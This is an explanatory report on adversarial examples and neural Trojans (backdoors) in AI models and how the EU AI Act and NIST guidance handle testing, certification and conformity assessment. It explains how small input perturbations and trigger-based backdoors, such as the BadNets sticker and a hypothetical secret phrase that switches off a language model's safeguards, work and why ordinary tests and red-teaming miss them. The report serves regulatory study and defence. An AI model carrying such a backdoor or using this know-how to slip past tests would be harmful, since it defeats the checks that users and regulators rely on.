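# Testing AI systems for adversarial examples and neural Trojans under the EU AI Act and NIST standards

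## What are adversarial examples and neural Trojans, and what does it mean to certify an AI system?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained AI model give a wrong output. A neural Trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour planted in the model itself that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can use either one to make a model fail when they choose, even if the model scores well in ordinary testing. The European Union's AI Act, a product-safety law adopted in 2024, names adversarial examples and covers Trojans by addressing the tampering that plants them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on both.

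### How a classifier works

Much of the research on these attacks uses image classifiers, which are also the easiest systems to explain. A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A neural network does this many times in layers, using the results of one layer as the inputs to the next. The last layer produces a probability for each possible label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

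A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs on a large set of labelled examples come close to the correct labels. The developer then measures accuracy, the share of correct answers, on labelled examples held back from training. That figure is a fair guide only to how the model will do on inputs similar to the held-back examples.

Both attackers and ordinary conditions, such as fog in front of a camera, can cause a model to make errors. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) classifies these causes by whether an adversary is responsible and by whether they affect the model, its inputs or its training data. An attacker creates an adversarial example by altering an input when the model is in use, but inserts a Trojan earlier, through the training data or the model itself.

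### Altering the input

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the network misclassify it. For every network and every image they tried, they found such a change that people could hardly see. Random noise did far less harm. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as large, which made the digits barely readable, reduced it only to 51 percent.

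Why should such small changes matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple addition. Consider a model with no layers at all, only one weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b

The x's are the 3,072 values of a small colour image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), each between 0 and 1, and b is a constant. Suppose that some weights are 0.01 and the rest are −0.01, and that a score above zero means "stop sign" and one below zero means "speed limit". A photograph of a stop sign scores 0.5.

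An attacker now changes every value by 8/255, about 3 percent of the range from dark to bright, which is hard to notice in a photograph. Where the weight is positive the attacker lowers the value, and where it is negative the attacker raises it. Each change moves the score by only 0.0003 or so, but all 3,072 of them move it the same way:

8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

The score drops from 0.5 to −0.46, so the model classifies the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. This calculation ignores input values already at the end of their range, which cannot move any further. If the model had twice as many inputs, with weights of the same size, the score would shift twice as much.

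Random changes almost never produce a shift this large. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change, most of the contributions would cancel out, and the typical shift would be 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the deliberate shift. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attacker.

For a linear model the arithmetic is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. Changing every pixel's brightness by a quarter of the full range, in the worst direction for the model, raised the error rate to 99 percent. For deep networks the argument is a hypothesis. Designers build these networks from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train, so the same kind of change should work on them. The deep network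 they tested misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits. Changes this large are easy to see, but people can still read the digits easily.

The definition of an adversarial example has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a small, well-crafted change to a natural-looking input that leads to a wrong output.

### Altering the model

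*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the first papers on Trojans in neural networks, considers a developer who pays an outside party to train a model or downloads one ready-made. To play the dishonest trainer, the researchers took 8,612 images of US traffic signs and made copies with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, pasted onto the sign. They labelled the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained a standard network on the mixture.

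| Test images | Honest model | Model with Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, correct | 89.7% | 87.8% |
| Speed-limit signs, correct | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| Warning signs, correct | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Average, correct | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Stop signs with sticker, labelled "speed limit" | not reported | 90.3% |

They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

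An ordinary accuracy test misses the Trojan because none of the held-back images carries the sticker. The one clue in the table is the fall of more than five points on speed-limit signs. Someone with a Trojan-free model for comparison might have questioned that drop, but a developer who outsources training usually has no such model and can only check whether accuracy clears a target. The same paper's experiments on handwritten digits offered no such clue. When the Trojan switched one digit for another, the error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly.

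Stickers can be adversarial examples as well as Trojan triggers. Gu and colleagues point to work by Evtimov and colleagues, who designed stickers that fool a sign classifier trained without tampering. The designer of such a sticker has to search for a pattern that exploits weaknesses the model already has. An attacker who plants a Trojan can choose any pattern, including an inconspicuous one, because the training has built in the response. But that attacker must act twice, once to tamper with the training and again to put the trigger in front of the finished system. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data.

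Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what the model learns. An attacker can use it to plant a Trojan or just to make the model worse. Model poisoning means tampering with a pre-trained component or a model's weights before the developer uses them. Article 15 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists both terms alongside adversarial examples, but that list does not mention Trojans by name.

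One attack can poison both the data and the model. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* poisoned the training data, and anyone who downloads the result receives a poisoned model. Gu and colleagues also took a Trojaned network for US signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting developer might. The new model classified 74.9 percent of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than one built on a clean network (72.7 percent). With the sticker present, its accuracy fell to 61.6 percent. A developer can therefore inherit a weakened form of a Trojan from a component without using any poisoned data.

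### Describing the attacker

No test covers every possible attacker, so a tester starts from a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *BadNets*, the attacker could alter the training in any way but had to return a network with the design the user specified, and never saw the images the user held back for testing. Changing these assumptions would have changed what the experiment measured.

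Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything, while in a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers use it to see how well the system holds up in the worst case.

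Keeping a model's weights secret offers limited protection, because adversarial examples made for one model can also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues made them for one digit classifier and tested them on others, which misclassified between 2 and 87 percent of them, depending on the pair. A developer therefore cannot assume that few adversarial examples will transfer.

Tests often limit the attacker with a single number, the perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change allowed to an input. A test result cannot be interpreted without knowing this budget. In the linear example, the attack succeeded with an ε of 8/255 for each value. With an ε of 1/255, the score would have moved by only 0.12 and the photograph would still have counted as a stop sign.

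The budget also determines which kinds of change are tested. A limit of 8/255 on every value rules out stickers, which change a small part of the image a lot. For Trojans, the more useful figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. It was 90.3 percent for the yellow square.

Both attacks also apply to data other than images. Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion and poisoning attacks on text models, and earlier ones on spam filters and malware detectors. In text, a Trojan's trigger can be a phrase.

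### What certification involves

Certifying a product means stating, based on evidence, that it meets specified requirements. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in the NIST guide *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, use the example of a water pipe. Suppose a buyer requires pipes that will not burst in normal use. A standard makes this requirement measurable by setting the pressure a pipe must withstand and a method for testing a sample. A laboratory runs the test and reports the results. The report alone does not certify the pipe. An assessor must review it, decide whether it shows that the pipe meets the requirement, and, if so, issue a certificate stating this.

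The value of certification depends heavily on the standard used. Carnahan and Phelps observe that a standard covering a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element is not enough for confidence in the pot's electrical safety. AI standards can easily have similar gaps. The Trojaned sign classifier could have passed a standard that measured only average accuracy on clean images, and a standard that tested only changes of up to 8/255 per value would also have missed the sticker.

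The AI Act broadly requires high-risk AI systems, those in categories where failure could seriously harm people's safety or rights, to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the definition of robustness and the provisions on it remain underspecified. That leaves hard choices to the standards, such as which attacks to test and how large a budget to allow. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, acknowledges in its opening recitals that these standards are late.

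In the international vocabulary that Carnahan and Phelps follow, only an independent body issues a certification. A manufacturer that vouches for its own product issues a supplier's declaration of conformity instead. Buyers and regulators generally accept a declaration when a faulty product poses little risk, or when there are penalties for selling one or ways to take it off the market. Accreditation is the procedure by which another body confirms that independent assessors are competent.

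The EU's legal term for this is conformity assessment, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. The provider is the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It uses the CE marking, also found on toys and appliances, to show that the system fulfils the requirements. Under the 2024 text, which the European Commission's *Article 43* page still displays although the 2026 regulation has amended it, providers of most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III assess themselves. In other cases, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, does the assessment. A system can therefore carry the CE marking even if no outsider has certified it in the stricter sense.

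NIST does not certify AI systems. According to its web page on the subject, Congress directed it to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and its taxonomy of attacks carries a notice that it has no force of law. NIST also says that it does not certify IT systems, products or modules. It does issue validation certificates for some security products, mainly cryptographic modules, after accredited private laboratories have tested them, but none of the validation programmes it lists covers AI models.

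## What does the EU AI Act require developers to test?

The AI Act does not require providers to run any particular attack on their systems. For high-risk systems, the duty to test comes from reading Article 15, on what a system must withstand, together with Article 9, on testing, and Annex IV, on records. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, requires "adversarial testing" of the most capable general-purpose models. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

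### Which high-risk systems, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists uses that generally make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, assessing credit and identifying people remotely from biometric data. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The page's example is software for robot-assisted surgery.

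Annex III systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, and Annex I systems a year later. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text, standards and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities that member states had to set up, and keeping to the original schedule would have risked a significant rise in providers' costs. This reasoning nearly amounts to an admission that providers cannot work out what to do from the articles alone.

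Providers of systems already on the market when the rules start to apply need not comply until the system's design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation does not specify whether retraining a model to remove a weakness counts as a significant change. If it does, a provider could lose the exemption by repairing the weakness.

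The Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars, the usual setting for research on altered traffic signs, because car safety laws are listed in Section B of Annex I. The EU intends to write corresponding requirements into the laws in that section instead. The 2026 regulation also moved machinery to Section B, with equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where sector laws already protect people at least as well as Articles 9 to 15 do, so that it can limit the overlap.

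### What a system must withstand

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Article 15(4), which covers robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this.

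Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their weaknesses and change how they are used, what they produce or how well they work. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

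These five verbs cover a good deal more than making a model hard to fool. Consider a tool that ranks CVs for an employer. An applicant might hide text in a CV, white on a white page, that pushes the score up. Someone who tampered with the training data might have planted a Trojan that gives top marks to any CV containing a certain phrase. The provider could meet the five demands like this:

| Verb | A possible measure | What a test would have to show |
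|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Check where training CVs came from; train the model on altered CVs | How often the known attacks still succeed |
| Detect | Flag hidden text; search the finished model for a trigger | How many attacks the detector misses, and how many false alarms it raises |
| Respond | Send a suspicious CV to a human recruiter | Whether the CV reaches the recruiter before it affects a decision |
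| Resolve | Remove poisoned records and retrain | Whether the trigger still works afterwards |
| Control | Limit how far one score can decide an outcome | How much harm a successful attack can still do |

Because the verbs are linked by "and", the natural reading is that a provider needs measures of every kind. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the article along with a summary that mentions only measures "to prevent cyber-attacks". The summary is not legally binding, and a provider who relied on it would overlook most of the list.

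The list of attacks in Article 15(5) covers some Trojans more clearly than others. It describes model poisoning as the manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", which covers a Trojaned network that a provider downloads and builds on. It does not obviously cover a Trojan that an attacker inserts by editing the weights of a finished model, because nobody then uses the altered model for further training. Such an attack might count as a model flaw, but the Act does not define that term. The list is also open-ended, so the general duty to resist attempts to alter outputs should still apply.

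That general duty also has a gap, because it concerns only attacks by "unauthorised third parties". A contractor who secretly plants a Trojan has permission to train the model but not to sabotage it, so the phrase can reasonably cover the contractor. It less easily covers the provider's own employees. The listed items on data and model poisoning don't have this limit, which is a reason to read them as covering attacks by insiders too.

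Article 15 does not specify an attack algorithm, a perturbation budget or a maximum attack success rate. Shortly before the Act was published, the law firm Lewis Silkin observed that it does little to explain the listed attacks or what measures would be "appropriate", and suggested that companies use NIST's report on the subject in the meantime. There is good reason to leave these details out of a law, because a budget of 8/255 per colour value makes sense for photographs but not for CVs, and any attack legislators chose in 2024 could soon have been out of date. Until standards specify these details, the provider chooses them.

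### The duty to test

The obligation to test comes from Article 9, on risk management, which appears in full on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the requirements of the same section of the Act. That section includes Article 15, which does not itself contain the word "test". A provider must therefore test a system's resistance to attack as well as its ordinary accuracy, rather than addressing resistance only in a written policy.

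Article 9(2) requires providers to analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. These can include attacks, even though an attack is not part of the system's intended purpose, because one can occur during intended use. In the example, the employer is using the ranking tool as intended when a dishonest applicant submits an altered CV. Research on such attacks goes back more than a decade, so a provider would struggle to call the risk unforeseeable.

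Providers may test at any time during development but must test before the system goes on the market or into service. Article 9(8) requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's intended purpose. A metric is the quantity the test measures, such as robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs still classified correctly after every attack in the test. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold. One sensible reading is a limit on how often the system may fail, with a stated level of confidence that it stays within that limit.

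Suppose the provider of the ranking tool decides in advance that hidden text may lift an unqualified applicant onto the shortlist in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and that the test must show this with 95 percent confidence. It adds hidden text to n randomly chosen CVs and finds that a share p of the attacks succeed. For a large sample, the upper limit for the true rate is approximately

p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

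With 38 successes in 1,000 attempts, p is 3.8 percent and the upper limit is about 4.8 percent, so the tool passes. With 45 successes, p is 4.5 percent, which is still under the threshold, but the upper limit is about 5.6 percent, so the tool fails. Fixing the threshold before the test prevents the provider from seeing the second result and then choosing 6 percent to turn it into a pass.

A provider can still choose an easy test. In the stop-sign example, a provider who set a budget of 1/255 in advance could have reported a pass. The statistics also assume that the test cases resemble what the system will face. That is plausible for CVs drawn at random, but attackers choose their methods deliberately. Passing a test against hidden text is no evidence that the system will resist an applicant who rewrites visible sentences to exploit the model. The calculation can be worthless for a Trojan,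 because if no test CV contains the trigger phrase, the measured success rate is zero however many CVs the provider tests.

A system can also pass with some risk remaining, because Article 9(5) requires only that the residual risk be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges this or by what scale, though the provider makes the initial judgement.

### What goes in the file

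Providers must keep technical documentation showing that the system complies, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents. Point 2(g), the most important for attack testing, covers the testing procedures and data, the test logs, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and the Act's other requirements. Someone responsible must date and sign each test report. Point 4 requires the provider to explain why the performance metrics suit the system, so a provider that chose a very small attack budget must at least defend that choice.

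Results of attack tests belong in the file because point 2(g) extends to compliance with all the relevant requirements, including Article 15(5). Point 2(h) covers only "cybersecurity measures put in place", so on its own it could be satisfied by a list of defences with no evidence that they work.

Other entries could help an assessor look for signs of a Trojan. Providers must describe where the training data came from and how they cleaned it, for example by detecting outliers. They must also describe any pre-trained systems from third parties and how they used or modified them. Neither entry requires evidence that the supplier tested the component.

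A provider may be able to obtain such evidence by contract. Under Article 25(4), as amended in 2026, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This requirement does not cover components released to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A company that downloads a free, open-source image network therefore lacks a commercial buyer's right to ask how the maker trained it, and must look for a Trojan using only the weights and whatever the maker has published.

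Article 13 requires providers to share some of the results with customers. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. A buyer should therefore be able to learn more from the instructions than from a CE marking alone, though how much more depends on how precisely the provider describes the attacks.

### Where the wording is unclear

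*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte, Rateike and Finck, is the most detailed legal analysis of these provisions. It compares the Act's terms with those of machine-learning research and identifies several that a provider could read in more than one way.

**Robustness and cybersecurity.** Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" both for tolerance of ordinary disturbances and for resistance to attack. Nolte and colleagues map the Act's "robustness" to the first meaning and its "cybersecurity" to the second. The text supports them, because adversarial examples appear only in Article 15(5). Other writers are less strict. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for instance, uses "robustness" in discussing Article 15 for a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. The choice of label has practical effects:

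| | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of failure | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | Attempts by unauthorised third parties |
| Required level | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with solutions suited to the circumstances and risks |
| Means | Technical and organisational measures | Technical solutions |
| Benchmarks the Commission must encourage | Named in Article 15(2) | Not named, but perhaps covered by "other relevant performance metrics" |
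| Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count | No | Yes |

The last row comes from the 2026 regulation. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A recital limits this to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration under that Act covers, so a declaration about only passwords and software updates should not excuse a provider from considering adversarial examples.

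A test result for random noise therefore counts toward Article 15(4) but cannot replace a result for Article 15(5). Noise is a much weaker test, as the stop-sign calculation showed. A report that gives a single "robustness" score without identifying the kind of disturbance tested does not show compliance with either paragraph.

A provider has to balance robustness against accuracy. Taken literally, the phrase "as resilient as possible" would require the provider to maximise robustness whatever the effect on accuracy, but Article 15(1) also requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Annex IV requires a record of such trade-offs.

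The phrase "where appropriate" must at least excuse a provider from measures that would serve no purpose. For example, a company that trains its model from scratch has no pre-trained component to check for poisoning. It is less clear whether the phrase also excuses measures that would be useful but expensive, such as a long search for a Trojan by methods that often miss it.

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets "appropriate" using the EU principle of proportionality and the safety-regulation rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, an organisation may stop reducing a risk when going further would cost far more than it is worth. On this reading, the provider of a CV tool could do less than the provider of a surgical robot.

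A provider that leaves out Trojan testing would do best to argue from risk, for example that it controlled the data and the training throughout. Expense is a weak argument on its own, because Article 15(5) of the Act ties the choice of solutions to "the relevant circumstances and the risks" without mentioning cost, and Article 9(5) requires providers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible". Nor can a provider justify the omission by saying that nobody asked for the tests. The qualifier "where appropriate" in Article 15(5) applies only to the list of measures, not to the opening duty to be resilient.

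Article 15(1) requires high-risk AI systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle. The reference to the lifecycle suggests that this most naturally means consistency over time, though it could also mean consistency between groups of people or between repeated runs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which translates the Act's requirements into verification methods, includes a check that the provider monitors changes in the data and evaluates how the system behaves under them.

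That check deals with accuracy as the world changes. Resistance to attack can decline after release even if neither the model nor its ordinary inputs change, because researchers and criminals invent better attacks. The text gives no reason to exclude cybersecurity from the word "consistently", and if the word does apply, a single round of testing before sale is not enough. Article 9 supports this reading by describing risk management as a continuous process with regular review.

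Interpreting the Act to forbid any gap between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack would be too strict. A model with 90 percent accuracy on clean inputs and 60 percent under attack may have inadequate cybersecurity, but Article 15(1) covers that separately by requiring an "appropriate" level.

The duty in Article 15 applies to the whole AI system, which includes sensors, software, backup mechanisms and human procedures as well as the model. Yet the article defines adversarial examples as inputs that cause the "AI model" to make a mistake, and most research also tests models in isolation. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, once a model becomes part of a deployed system, the law's focus shifts from protecting the model to making sure the system resists manipulation.

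Testing the model alone and testing the whole system can give different results. A model that misreads an altered CV does little harm if a recruiter reads every CV anyway. Conversely, a model that passes in the laboratory may be deployed behind software that extracts text from files incorrectly, which gives an attacker another way in. Legal compliance depends on the result for the whole system, so a model test alone proves neither a breach nor compliance.

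A provider who relies on safeguards elsewhere in the system must test those too. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* lists a suitable method, chaos engineering, in which testers deliberately introduce faults in conditions close to real operation. But many safeguards activate only when something looks wrong. The Trojaned classifier in *BadNets* misread a real stop sign with 95 percent confidence, so a fallback triggered by low confidence would not have activated.

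### Testing general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many kinds of task and serve as the basis for many products. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. None of these duties requires the provider to test the model against attacks. If another company builds a high-risk system on an ordinary general-purpose model, Article 15 applies to that system.

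Stronger duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 55(1)(a), providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or possible harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and can spread at scale through products built on the models.

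In this setting, adversarial testing mostly means red-teaming, in which testers act as malicious users and try to make the model do something dangerous, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack. An adversarial-example test of an image classifier starts with the correct answer and a fixed limit on how much the image may be changed, then counts the classifier's errors. A red team has no such answer or limit. It searches for harmful behaviour that the developer may not have anticipated, and often reports a description of what it found instead of an error rate. The two methods sometimes overlap. For example, a string of characters optimised to make a chatbot answer forbidden questions is both an adversarial example and a red-teaming tool.

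The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, commits signatories to state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and lists red-teaming as one possible method. The chapter concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also assign responsibility for managing these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, all of which a provider must describe in its safety framework.

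By August 2025 the signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. Signing is voluntary. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the recitals to the 2026 regulation state that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

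Article 55 does not mention Trojans. The best argument that it requires providers to search for them starts from a provision quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, which requires providers to assess systemic risks and their sources, including sources in the model's development. A Trojan that switched off a model's safeguards whenever a user typed a secret phrase would be such a source, and it would spread to every product that other companies built on the model.

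The argument is weaker for Trojans unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The definition of systemic risk covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. A Trojan that made a language model favour one company's products could do widespread damage, but a far less capable model could carry the same Trojan, so it is doubtful that Article 55(1)(a) requires a provider to look for it.

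Article 55(1)(d) may fill part of the gap by requiring adequate cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Nolte and colleagues read it alongside recital 115, which lists concerns such as leaks, theft, unauthorised access and circumvention of safety measures. Good protection makes it harder for an intruder to plant a Trojan, but it does not reveal one already introduced through poisoned training data. Article 55 also has no list like the one in Article 15(5), which names poisoning explicitly.

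Even where the duty covers Trojans, ordinary red-teaming is a poor way to fulfil it. If the trigger is a random sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000³, or a trillion, possible sequences. A red team that tried a million of them would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the trigger. If it used a million prompts that each contained a thousand different sequences, the chance would rise to about one in a thousand. A provider could therefore truthfully document a very large red-teaming effort that had little chance of detecting the Trojan.

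### What the AI Office can do about it

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these duties but could not enforce them for the first year. The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as a sequence of steps that begins with requests for documents and information. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists access to a model for evaluation as another power. That access matters most for testing because it would let the AI Office check a provider's results against its own. In serious cases, the Office may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

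In its published answers to providers' questions, the European Commission indicates that the Office will first try "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only where dialogue is not sufficient. A provider might therefore change its adversarial testing after a private conversation, without any public decision to show other companies what the Office considers adequate.

The Commission has taken formal action over generative AI under other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexually explicit images connected with the company's Grok tool. The investigation was under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and concerned harmful content, not adversarial examples or Trojans.

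## Who checks the evidence, and what pushes a developer to test?

For most kinds of high-risk system, the company that ran the attack tests must check them itself before sale, and no outside party has to. National authorities can inspect the results later. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, some biometric systems and many regulated products must go to an outside assessor.

### Which route a system takes

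The route depends on why the system counts as high-risk.

| System | Example | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Tool that ranks CVs | The provider |
| Biometric system, standards applied in full | Software that infers emotions from faces | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, standards missing or applied in part | The same software | A notified body |
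| Product in Section A of Annex I | Surgical robot | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body |
| Product in Section B of Annex I | Car, industrial machine | Whoever the product's own law requires, outside Article 43 |

The provider of the CV tool follows the "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. It checks its own quality management system, which is its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. It then checks that the technical documentation meets the Act's requirements and matches how it developed the system. The same company therefore picks the attacks, sets the perturbation budget, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough.

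Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, add that the Annex VI check happens only once, with no equivalent of the later audits that a notified body carries out. All four researchers work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves outside assessors, so they have a professional stake in outside assessment, but the text of the annex supports them. Article 43(6), as the European Commission reproduces it, allows the Commission to extend notified-body checks to the rest of Annex III without new legislation by Parliament. The Commission would first have to consider how well internal control works and whether the bodies have enough capacity.

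A provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. Following one gives a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to meet the requirements the standard covers. The delay in writing these standards favours outside checks by a notified body for now. Once they exist, a provider that follows them in full can assess itself without a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

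The manufacturer of a surgical robot follows the procedure in the medical-device rules, with the AI Act's requirements added. An AI component in a Section A product is high-risk only if the product's own law calls for third-party assessment, so a third party normally assesses it. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues list toys and certain watercraft among the products affected. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI, as long as they also apply standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

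Most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, even in the higher risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the same rule therefore excludes AI safety components in those devices from the high-risk category, so Article 15 does not apply to them. Their criticism covers all custom-made devices except implants in the highest risk class.

### What a notified body can demand

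The European Commission's *Annex VII* page lists a notified body's powers. The body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires. It may ask for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It may also visit the premises where the provider develops the system, and it can test the system again during later audits.

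Access to the training data helps most against data poisoning. An assessor who could see the training set from *BadNets* might notice that every stop sign with a yellow sticker had the wrong label. If the data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. But an assessor cannot find a Trojan inherited from a downloaded component by examining the provider's data.

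Under point 4.5 of Annex VII, the notified body gets access to the model and its parameters only if this is necessary, it makes a reasoned request, and it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

This restriction matters because white-box attacks depend on the weights. In the stop-sign example, the attacker had to know which weights were positive and which were negative. For a deep network, the tester needs the gradient, a list showing how much a slight change in each input value would change the output. With the weights, a computer can calculate the whole list in roughly the time it takes to run the model a few times.

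A tester who can only send images and read scores has to estimate the list. The simplest method changes one value at a time, so an image with 3,072 values takes 3,073 queries, including one for the unaltered image. Repeating that for 40 steps on each of 1,000 test images would take

3,073 × 40 × 1,000 ≈ 123 million queries

More efficient methods need far fewer queries. But if the system returns only a label and no score, most small changes to the input leave the answer the same, so the tester can't tell which change to try next. Some tests for Trojans inspect the model's weights directly, so they are impossible without access to the weights.

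Under point 4.5, a notified body has to find its other methods insufficient before it can ask for the weights. But when a query-only attack fails, the body can't tell from the result whether the model is strong or the attack is weak. It could justify its request by arguing that a query-only test is never sufficient evidence about the worst case. It is unclear whether providers and courts would accept this argument.

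Under point 4.4, a notified body can avoid the problem by requiring the provider to run the white-box test and hand over the logs, so the weights never leave the company. This works well if the body specifies the attack and the provider is honest and competent, but it is a poor way to find a Trojan planted by an employee, because the same employee might run the test.

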